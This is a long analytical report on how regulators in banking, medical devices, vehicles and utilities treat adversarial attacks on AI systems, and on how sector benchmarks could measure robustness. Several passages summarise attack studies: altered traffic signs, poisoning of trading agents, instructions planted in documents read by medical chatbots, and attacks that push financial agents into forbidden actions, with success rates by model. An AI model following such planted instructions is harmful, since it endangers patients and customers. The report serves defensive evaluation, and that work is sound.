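| Face checks, trading programs and exchanges | fraudsters, dishonest traders, state-linked hackers | camera feeds, orders, headlines, stolen credentials | staff review, trading halts, transfer limits | yes, though only the face checks clearly involved fooling a learned model |
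| Medical scans | dishonest clinics, intruders | the image, before anyone reads it | radiologists, earlier scans, signatures where hospitals use them | none confirmed |
| Medical chatbots | patients, makers of malicious software, dishonest suppliers | messages, documents, training data | fixed drug lists, doctors, pharmacists | tests only |
| Traffic signs and driverless cars | vandals, protesters | signs, objects in the road, laser signals | sign memory, stored maps, other sensors, braking | yes with cones; tests only for altered signs and lasers |
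| Satellite navigation | mostly armed forces | radio signals | crews, controllers, inertial sensors, ground beacons | yes, routinely, but the receivers contain no learned model |
| Water treatment | state-linked hackers | controller settings, sensor readings | rule checkers, staff who can run the plant by hand | intrusions yes; evasion of a learned alarm no |
| Power grids | state-linked hackers, possibly traders | breakers, meter readings, weather data | consistency checks, protected meters, spare capacity | intrusions yes; hidden false measurements no |

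## What each sector accepts as robust enough

None of the main rules and guidelines for banks, medical devices, vehicles and utilities sets a maximum attack success rate. Several industries have precise limits for accidental failures, because engineers can estimate how often those happen from tests and past experience. Limits are harder to set for attacks, because few appear in incident records and an attacker can repeat whatever works. Regulators instead expect companies to document which threats they considered and what they did about them. In some sectors a company has to convince an official that its product is robust enough before selling it, and in others the company makes that judgment itself.

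### Banks

US guidance on banks' models doesn't mention attackers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, covers statistical models and most machine learning, so it applies to the models that score loans and payments. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design and that the bank compare the model's outputs with what later happened. It discusses unintentional problems, such as poor data, wrong assumptions and using a model for a purpose it doesn't suit. The words "fraud" and "security" don't appear.

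Some of these checks could still reveal an attack. If borrowers were lying to get past a credit model, the bank would eventually see more defaults than the model had predicted. By then it would have lent the money, and it couldn't tell from the figures alone whether borrowers had lied or the economy had got worse.

The guidance also isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a broken law. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it wouldn't cover a trading program that uses a language model to read the news. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, promises a public request for information on how banks use such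 AI.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes much closer to simulating a real attack. Authorities select the most important banks and other financial firms, and each must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target the firm. They spend at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems behind its critical services, without most of its staff knowing about the test. Afterwards, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses.

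These tests have no pass mark. A firm whose defences fail still meets its duty if it runs the test properly and deals with what the testers find. DORA also doesn't require testers to attack a learned model. Since testers imitate known attackers, they would probably start by deceiving staff or stealing passwords, as the Binance thieves did. That is a sensible priority, but a bank could complete several tests without learning how easily someone can evade its fraud model.

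The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that do cover generative AI and AI agents. Its guidelines aren't law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk, which gives them more weight than the US guidance.

Light rules for fraud models are easier to defend because the bank usually pays for the model's mistakes. US law, for example, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card payments to $50. The bank therefore has a reason to improve its model even if no regulator tells it to. That reason is weaker for scams in which customers send the money themselves, since banks often don't have to refund the loss.

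### Medical devices

Medical device makers must satisfy a regulator before selling a device. A 2022 US law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Its central requirement is that manufacturers have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). They must also have a plan for weaknesses found after the sale. The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), recommends what evidence to submit.

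"Cybersecure" most naturally means that nobody can break into the device. In the CT-GAN experiment, though, the attacker altered the scan on the hospital's network, and software that then misread it would have been working as designed. Two other documents address such attacks more directly, according to the law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. A draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025 lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats. CR515, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation that the FDA has formally recognised, describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning.

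FDA guidance is only a recommendation, whether draft or final, but reviewers can make it hard to ignore because manufacturers are waiting for their decisions. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in reviewers' questions about threats such as data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. Submissions should include a threat model that covers AI, as well as the results of penetration tests and fuzz tests, which feed a program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks.

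This evidence would show that a manufacturer had considered attacks, but not necessarily that the device withstands them. Fuzz tests mostly find inputs that crash software, whereas a subtly altered X-ray produces a normal-looking report. The draft also recommends adversarial training, which only partly worked in the chest X-ray study, but it doesn't specify how much resistance would be enough.

The FDA's usual route to market does little to establish adversarial robustness. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and most had to be "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If nobody ever attacked the older device, matching its performance doesn't show that the new one can resist attacks. More helpfully, the FDA lets a manufacturer agree in advance on certain future changes to a device, so a plan that included retraining against newly discovered attacks could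 spare the manufacturer a new application each time.

By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. Doctronic's prescription chatbot instead operates under an agreement with Utah.

### Cars and aircraft

A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe.

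The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It isn't in force yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and blocking it would take objections from more than a fifth of them. The second version is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country has to write it into national rules before it applies there.

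Both versions rely on a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that an altered stop sign won't cause a collision because the car also checks a stored map and brakes for crossing traffic. Evidence could come from simulations, a test track and public roads. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

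A safety case deals with attacks better than a fixed test does, because it can cover the whole car and the manufacturer can revise it when a new attack appears. But because the manufacturer writes it, it will omit any attack that the manufacturer's engineers didn't think of, and an assessor may not think of that attack either.

The car must also drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this as a general concept, which each manufacturer has to interpret and explain. The standard could be useful for altered signs. If nearly everyone can read a stop sign with stickers on it but the car can't, the car is doing worse than a careful driver. The comparison is less clear for the pictures that made production cars detect false signs, since some people also took them for real signs. Human drivers have no equivalent of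 a laser scanner, so for false laser signals the comparison would have to be between outcomes, such as whether a careful driver would also have hit the pedestrian.

An older rule on vehicle cybersecurity, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers attacks more directly. The manufacturer must assess every threat on a long list, plus any other relevant risk, and protect the vehicle in proportion to those risks. The approval authority then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own testing wasn't "appropriate and sufficient". At least once a year, the manufacturer must confirm that its defences still work.

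The list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors. A sticker on a road sign is harder to classify, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and the sticker doesn't alter any of these. A manufacturer could argue that a misread sign belongs in the safety case. It doesn't matter much whether the safety case or the cybersecurity documentation covers it, as long as one does, but a manufacturer with separate safety and security teams could easily leave it out of both.

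Regulation 155 also comes closest to a numerical threshold. Each national authority sets its own "minimum performance levels" for the requirements and must upload them to a secure database before granting its first approval. Other authorities can then object, which matters because a manufacturer can seek approval in one country and sell in the others, so it has a reason to choose a lenient authority. The levels aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerns attacks on a learned model.

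Neither regulation binds the United States, where most of the robotaxis described earlier operate. The US road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027, according to a notice listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks.

UN delegates are still discussing how to deal with AI specifically. At an October 2026 meeting, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside their existing ones for safety and cybersecurity, which would avoid special tests for AI products. Japan raised the concern that when a single model does all of a car's driving, investigators may be unable to find out why it made a mistake. This would also make it harder to find out whether someone had caused the mistake deliberately.

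EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed guidance for machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside them. The 2024 version expects applicants to identify the security threats that machine learning introduces, document their defences and check that those defences work. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The binding rule for large aircraft already requires manufacturers to identify, assess and reduce the risk of deliberate electronic interference, but it too sets no numerical threshold.

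### Water and power

Guidance on AI in utilities is voluntary, and the binding rules were written for ordinary computer systems. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and recommend keeping people in charge and making sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. NIST is adapting its voluntary AI risk framework for critical infrastructure.

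This advice fits the evidence from the 2026 intrusions at water utilities, since running equipment by hand would work equally well after an attack on a learned model. But no inspector checks whether utilities follow it.

US water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. They send only the certificate and keep the assessment, so the EPA can't judge whether the assessment covers false sensor readings.

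Large US power companies face much stricter rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards, auditors check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover areas such as who can access important systems and how quickly the company reviews software updates. They have no requirements specific to machine learning models.

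One NERC standard is directly relevant to false measurements. It requires companies to protect the real-time data that control centres send each other against alteration in transit. It doesn't cover the links between a substation's meters and its control centre, where an attacker could add the false readings described by Liu, Ning and Reiter, so a company could comply fully and still be exposed to that attack.

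The standards also place the lightest duties on small sites, including most wind and solar farms. This makes sense when sites fail one at a time, but the attack in Poland hit many small sites at once, and losing a larger group could matter as much as losing one big power station.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the same wording for several of these sectors, requiring "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). In the Act, robustness mainly means coping with errors and faults, while resistance to attackers comes under cybersecurity. The article explicitly covers both data poisoning and evasion attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model err.

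The EU AI Act sets no test or numerical threshold for robustness. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks, and developers must tell buyers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested for. Two developers could report very different levels, and each could argue that its own was appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

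It is unclear whether Article 15 covers borrowers who lie to a credit-scoring system. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, whereas a borrower who overstates their income on the lender's own form is a customer using the system normally. The article's reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake suggests that it covers this lie, but a lender could argue that detecting dishonest customers is a different duty.

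Whether Article 15 applies at all depends on how the Act classifies the system:

| AI system | Treatment under the Act | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | high-risk | from 2 December 2027 |
| Detection of financial fraud | exempt from the credit-scoring category | no |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | exempt from the biometric category | no |
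| Medical software that needs outside assessment under device law | high-risk | from 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | high-risk | from 2 December 2027 |
| Component of a utility used only for cybersecurity | not a safety component | no |
| Safety component of a car or aircraft | high-risk, but left to vehicle or aviation law | not directly |

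The Act names adversarial attacks, yet Article 15 doesn't cover fraud detectors or face checks, which criminals target every day. This is because the Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, not by how often they are attacked. A credit model can unfairly refuse someone a loan, whereas a fraud model's failures mostly cost the bank money. That reasoning works less well for face checks, since a stolen identity can leave an innocent person with debts.

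The learned alarms in the water experiments might or might not count as safety components under the Act. An alarm that detects dangerous pressure probably would, because it protects people and equipment, but one sold only to detect intruders probably wouldn't, even if it used the same model and readings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition to components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The failure criterion should stop developers from avoiding the rules just by describing a safety alarm as an efficiency tool.

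Cars and aircraft are regulated separately, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under vehicle or aviation law. Type-approval rules for cars may therefore eventually adopt the wording of Article 15, but no date is set. The Commission can also limit how Article 15 applies to medical devices and some other products if the law for those products already gives equivalent protection.

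The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The July amendment delayed it, mainly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. Those standards may eventually define "appropriate" more precisely.

Many existing systems will remain exempt even after the new dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that a high-risk system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly. A credit model first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 15. The rule also gives its developer a reason to avoid redesigning it, even when a redesign may be the best response to a new attack. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

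Under the Act, a developer of credit-scoring software assesses its own compliance, while a medical device that uses AI generally needs approval from an outside body. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing is meant to find large-scale risks, so it wouldn't show whether a hospital's chatbot ignores an instruction hidden in a patient's notes.

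### Limits for accidents, none for attacks

The table compares the main rules. None of them sets a public figure for how often an attack may succeed.

| Rule or guidance | What the company has to show | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | sound design, testing and monitoring | the bank itself | not enforceable |
| DORA penetration tests | a realistic attack on live systems and a plan for repairs | financial authority | law |
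| US medical device law | reasonable assurance of cybersecurity before sale | FDA | law, with AI details in non-binding documents |
| UN Regulation 155 | risk assessment, defences and test results | national approval authority | law in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | a safety case for the whole driving system | national approval authority | not yet in force |
| AI principles from CISA and partners | nothing | nobody | voluntary |
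| NERC security standards | specified controls on access, software and data | auditors | law, with large fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity | the developer or an outside body | law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The same industries do set figures for accidents. Designers of large aircraft must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, originally suggested an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Grid planners follow a rule that sets no probability but requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component.

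These limits depend on failures being random. Suppose a car's camera misses one stop sign in 10,000 and its map omits one in 10,000. If the two errors are independent, both occur at the same junction once in 100 million (0.0001 × 0.0001), which might be acceptable. But an attacker can look for a junction where the map is out of date and alter the sign there. The car may then fail at that junction nearly every time, even though both components are as reliable as before elsewhere.

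The two kinds of figure can differ widely, as they do in satellite navigation. Aircraft lose GPS to interference so often that no equipment relying on GPS alone could meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

### What a 5 percent success rate would mean

A single limit for all sectors would also be a mistake, because the same attack success rate can lead to very different harm. Suppose criminals try 10,000 fraudulent payments, 5 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the bank $200:

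$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \$200 = \$100{,}000$$

A defence that halved the success rate would save the bank $50,000, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that, including the cost of the legitimate payments it blocked. If the attempts are independent, the loss would usually fall between about $91,000 and $109,000. In practice it could vary much more, because thieves who find a method that works will use it again.

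Suppose driverless cars approach altered stop signs 10,000 times and miss them at the same 5 percent rate. They would enter a junction without stopping 500 times. If one in 100 of those cases led to a collision with another vehicle, there would be five collisions, and some of the victims would be people who had never chosen to ride in a driverless car. Braking for crossing traffic could reduce the number of collisions even if the cars missed just as many signs.

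The harm also builds up differently, because a single altered sign affects every car that passes, while a card thief needs a new card once the bank blocks the old one. At a junction used by 400 driverless cars a day, a 5 percent failure rate would mean that 20 cars a day missed the sign until somebody noticed. The failures might also be spread unevenly, as the four-car study showed. A fleet of identical cars could read 19 out of 20 altered signs correctly and miss the other one almost every time.

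The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at more than $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of a new safety rule. This valuation doesn't allow a manufacturer to sell a car that it knows will miss one altered stop sign in 20, even if the company pays for the crashes.

For utilities, even the average loss in dollars can mislead. In this invented comparison, a bank and a water company have the same average:

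| Target | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10,000 | 5% | $200 | $100,000 |
| Water company | 1 | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |

The bank loses roughly the same amount every year, while the water company loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $2 million in the other, which a small utility might not be able to afford. A persistent attacker would make this worse, because 14 independent attempts have a 51 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

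The acceptable failure rate can differ even between two uses of the same medical model. Suppose a model misses 5 percent of the visible tumours on scans that someone has attacked. Most of the patients with missed tumours should still get the right diagnosis if a radiologist promptly and independently reads every scan. But if the hospital sends patients home whenever the model reports a normal scan, all of them would leave undiagnosed.

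## What a benchmark for one sector would have to measure

To set separate limits for a bank and a water company, a regulator would need to know how each one's AI systems perform under attack. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. The best-known robustness benchmarks cover photographs and tables of records. They test every model against the same attacker, so they leave out most of what differs between sectors.

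### What the general benchmarks fix

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks image classifiers. Every model in a ranking is tested on the same photographs, with the same perturbation budget and the same attack, AutoAttack, which runs four methods in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The benchmark excludes some designs, such as models that behave randomly, because these often defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

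In 2021 the leading model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified about 66.6 percent of them correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 models in four rankings, none newer than 2024, and reports that the leader now reaches 75.28 percent. That model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. A company that adopted the more robust model would therefore see more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

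*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) does something similar for tabular data, covering loans, intensive-care patients, phishing, malware and network traffic. Its attack preserves the relationships between columns and is designed to produce the result an attacker would want, such as an approved loan. The table shows the accuracy of five kinds of neural network on the loan data.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
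|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.1% |

A lender choosing by accuracy without an attack would have ranked the most robust of the ordinarily trained networks last. Adversarial training improved two networks' performance under attack, but TabNet scored zero after it, even without an attack. A score of zero on a yes-or-no question suggests that the figures cover only loans the lender should refuse, and that TabNet had learned to approve every loan.

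Besides tree-based models, TabularBench leaves out the attacker's costs and whatever the lender does after the model gives its answer.

### What the sector cases add

Researchers still often skip the most basic requirement, which is that an altered input could occur in practice. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes an unrestricted attack on network-traffic records that put values as high as 247,739 into a field meant to hold one of a few connection states. A version of the attack that followed the field's rules took little extra time. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) assumes the attacker can change every field, and lists this assumption among its limitations.

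A fraud benchmark also has to measure the attacker's profit. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* does this by subtracting the attacker's costs from the gain. If a disguise costs a thief $15, using it for a $200 purchase leaves $185, but a $20 purchase leaves only $5. A test that only counts changed predictions treats the two as equal. The bank doesn't need to know the thief's exact costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs will also withstand those who have to pay more. But it has to consider the gain, because a defence that treats all attacks as equally important can do worse against thieves who concentrate on the most valuable purchases.

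Testers can measure the damage to trading programs directly in money. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), the group of AI agents with the best returns when not under attack beat holding the same asset by 12.27 percentage points. One attack on its data cut its return by 12.01 points and a second cut it by 12.38, each erasing about all of that advantage. A differently organised group earned less but lost only 1.45 points under the second attack.

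Most financial benchmarks for language models test knowledge and reasoning, as *FinSafetyBench* (2026) points out. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests AI agents in 31 simulated financial workplaces where they can change a database. An attack succeeds if it causes a forbidden action in the simulation, which is much closer to system-level success than an improper reply. The benchmark includes 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory cases, each tested with eight attack techniques.

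| Model behind the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than Sonnet, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on a larger share of Haiku's weaknesses. The last column matters more for an attacker who can try all eight. Newer models may do better.

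In medicine, the severity of an error matters as much as its frequency. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, planted false instructions in documents given to medical chatbots and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 4 for harm. Two older open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, each gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4 percent of cases. The rate of severe harm was 1.6 percent for Qwen and 37.5 percent for Llama, a difference that the usual attack success rate would not show. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because the researchers counted the grader's unreadable verdicts, 27 percent of the total across all models and defences, as the worst outcome.

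A medical benchmark also has to count what an AI system leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases drawn from real consultations. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test, made up more than 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors. Nobody attacked the systems, but an attacker could try to cause such omissions, and a benchmark that counted only dangerous recommendations would miss them.

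The same study tested how well the human check works rather than assuming it does. In a randomised trial with 101 doctors, those with AI help did better than those without, but they often left out good advice from the AI and scored below many AI systems working alone. Researchers could test resistance to attack by repeating the trial with manipulated advice about invented patients.

Some human checks are too expensive to include. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied AI agents that buy online services, with a median payment of $0.007. Having a person review one payment costs about $1, or 143 times the median payment, so a benchmark shouldn't assume human review.

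Adaptive attackers are the hardest to standardise. The maintainers of RobustBench welcome attacks designed for a particular defence but say on their website that these cannot be part of a standard test. Pai and Xian (2026) offer a partial solution in a benchmark also called *FraudBench*, unrelated to the loan and payment experiments described earlier. A language model plays a caller who tries to defraud a bank's AI agent and changes tactics after a refusal. The agent has to remember what the caller said earlier, because a transfer that would be fine for an honest customer is unsafe if the caller has already admitted that the money belongs to someone else. Four agents handled between 49 and 65 percent of 107 scenarios safely. The caller follows an attack plan that people wrote in advance, so it adapts less than a determined criminal would.

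The hardest requirement differs between sectors:

| System | Hardest requirement | A test to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and credit models | the attacker's costs and gains | Zeng and colleagues' FraudBench, with prices added |
| Financial agents | attackers who adapt | FinVault, with a caller like Pai and Xian's |
| Medical scans | the outcome after a doctor compares earlier scans | the CT-GAN readings by radiologists who didn't know about the tampering |
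| Medical chatbots | harm, including omissions | MPIB, with NOHARM's ratings |
| Cars | the whole car's response, over enough runs | the sign metrics that allow for a car's memory |
| Water treatment | physical damage, which nobody can risk in a working plant | the SWaT testbed |
| Power grids | operators' response to a false estimate | the standard simulated grids, with trained operators |

### How many trials are enough

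The formula given earlier for random audits also works for attack tests. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate *p* is the value at which the chance of that result falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for 30 or more attempts. For three, the table gives the exact value.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
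|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to the four-car study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which tested each combination of sign, attack and car in three runs. Taken alone, each of the 28 combinations with no successes could involve an attack that works more than half the time. Probably not all 28 attacks were that good, but the results don't rule out a few. The researchers said they didn't have the resources for 30 or more runs per combination, and even 30 runs with no successes would have lowered the upper bound on the success rate only to about 10 percent. At ten minutes a run, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 5,000 hours of driving.

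Small samples can also exaggerate success. The thalidomide attack on GPT-5 worked in all five attempts, but an attack with a true success rate of 48 percent would do the same about 2.5 percent of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). So 48 percent is the lower end of the usual two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves 2.5 percent at each end.

Comparing systems also takes more cases than many benchmarks contain. Srivastava and Paul have about 30 cases for each type of fraud, which they say gives a margin of error of ±19 percentage points. Reducing it to ±10 points would take at least 97 cases per type. Pai and Xian use 107 scenarios with one attempt at each, so their scores have a margin of about ±9 points.

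Repeating the same attacks doesn't make up for testing too few different ones. Suppose testers drive a car past 100 altered signs 30 times each without a failure. If each sign would fool the car either every time or never, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 independent results, and the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Neither bound covers attacks the testers didn't think of, so larger samples can't replace adaptive attackers.

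### Why realistic tests are scarce

Private data is one obstacle to building such a benchmark. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy searched for public tables of real records with known relationships between columns and found only five that met their requirements. Banks sometimes cooperate, and in a doctoral thesis Simonetto applied the same methods to a real use case from BGL BNP Paribas. But real data can be unrepresentative. Srivastava and Paul had payment records from only six AI agents, one of which had made 81.6 percent of the payments, so they compared their benchmark's prices with sellers' listed prices instead.

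Commercial systems are usually closed, and testers may have to keep details confidential. The researchers who tested the four cars agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which. This probably made it easier to report the flaws, but a buyer can't find out which car missed the stop signs.

Publishing a working attack could help criminals, while withholding it makes results hard to check. None of the three attacks in the four-car study had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. One rebuilt attack succeeded 84.5 percent of the time in a laboratory comparison, against 60.5 percent in the original paper. As a compromise, Lee, Jang and Choi published their medical benchmark without the instructions planted in documents, which other researchers can restore only with a separate file.

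Once a test is public, developers can also tune their models to it. Wu and colleagues keep some cases private. To check whether this exposes tuning, they had two models memorise the public cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. Pai and Xian left 43 extra scenarios out of their reported results but released them, so a developer could train on those too.

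### Who could run the tests

An independent laboratory could keep the attacks secret, test companies' systems and publish only the scores. This would deal with both tuning to the test and the danger of publishing attacks. However, a company that hosts its own model during the test would see the attacks and could block those particular ones afterwards. The laboratory would therefore have to run its own copy of the system or regularly replace the attacks. Outsiders couldn't check the laboratory's work, so a second laboratory should repeat a sample of the tests.

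Regulators could use powers they already have. European authorities could ask the testers who attack banks under DORA to include the fraud detection model, and vehicle approval authorities could add altered road signs to their cybersecurity tests. But they may lack the specialists, and a pass mark could encourage companies to stop improving once they reach it. Publishing a dated score with the attacker's budget would be less likely to falsely reassure people than issuing a certificate.

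Banks could instead run public test code on their own records, which would keep customer data private. Because they would be assessing their own models, a supervisor could repeat a few tests at random to check the results. This may be enough for card fraud, where the bank pays for most of the model's mistakes, but it would work poorly for cars or medical chatbots, whose failures injure other people.

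### A specification for prescription renewals

A service like Utah's prescription pilot would be a good subject for a first sector benchmark. The task is narrow, testers could use invented patients to avoid the privacy problem, and the state could require the company to provide a copy of the system for testing as a condition of their agreement.

| Part of the benchmark | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
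| System | a full copy of the service, connected to invented medical records and a dummy pharmacy |
| Attackers | a patient who wants to keep taking a drug that a doctor would stop; an outsider who can add text to a document the service reads |
| What they can change | the patient's answers and photographs, or the outsider's document, but not the pharmacy records or the list of permitted drugs |
| Budget | $100 and two hours per case |
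| Adaptation | testers know the defences, and a new team attacks again after the company makes repairs |
| Success | an order reaches the dummy pharmacy, and doctors who know the patient's true history judge it unsafe |
| Harm | a grade from 0 to 4, with severe cases reported separately and omitted warnings included |
| Honest patients | one for every attacker, with wrongly refused renewals counted as harm |
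| Sample | 300 independent cases for each type of attacker |

If none of the 300 cases caused severe harm, the upper bound on the rate of severe harm for that type of attacker would be about 1 percent. Testing both types would take up to 1,200 hours of testers' time. That is a lot of time, but much less than the driving needed to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 for a single car.

The benchmark should report results with and without the doctors' review, because the review changes how many unsafe orders reach the pharmacy but not how easy the chatbot is to fool. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks produce an unsafe order. If doctors check every order in advance and catch 80 percent of the unsafe ones, 8 reach the pharmacy. If they check a random 10 percent afterwards, all 40 reach it, and the doctors discover about 3 at the same catch rate.

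Before relying on the scores, the testers should also run weakened copies of the service, such as one without the records lookup, and confirm that these score worse. Srivastava and Paul did this with five detectors whose order of strength they already knew, and their benchmark ranked all five correctly.

Professional testers may lie more skilfully than most patients, so the benchmark could overstate the danger from ordinary users. It could also understate the danger, because reviewing doctors who know about the test are likely to be more careful than usual. The state could reduce that second problem by mixing the invented patients into the doctors' normal work over several months, while blocking test orders from reaching a real pharmacy.
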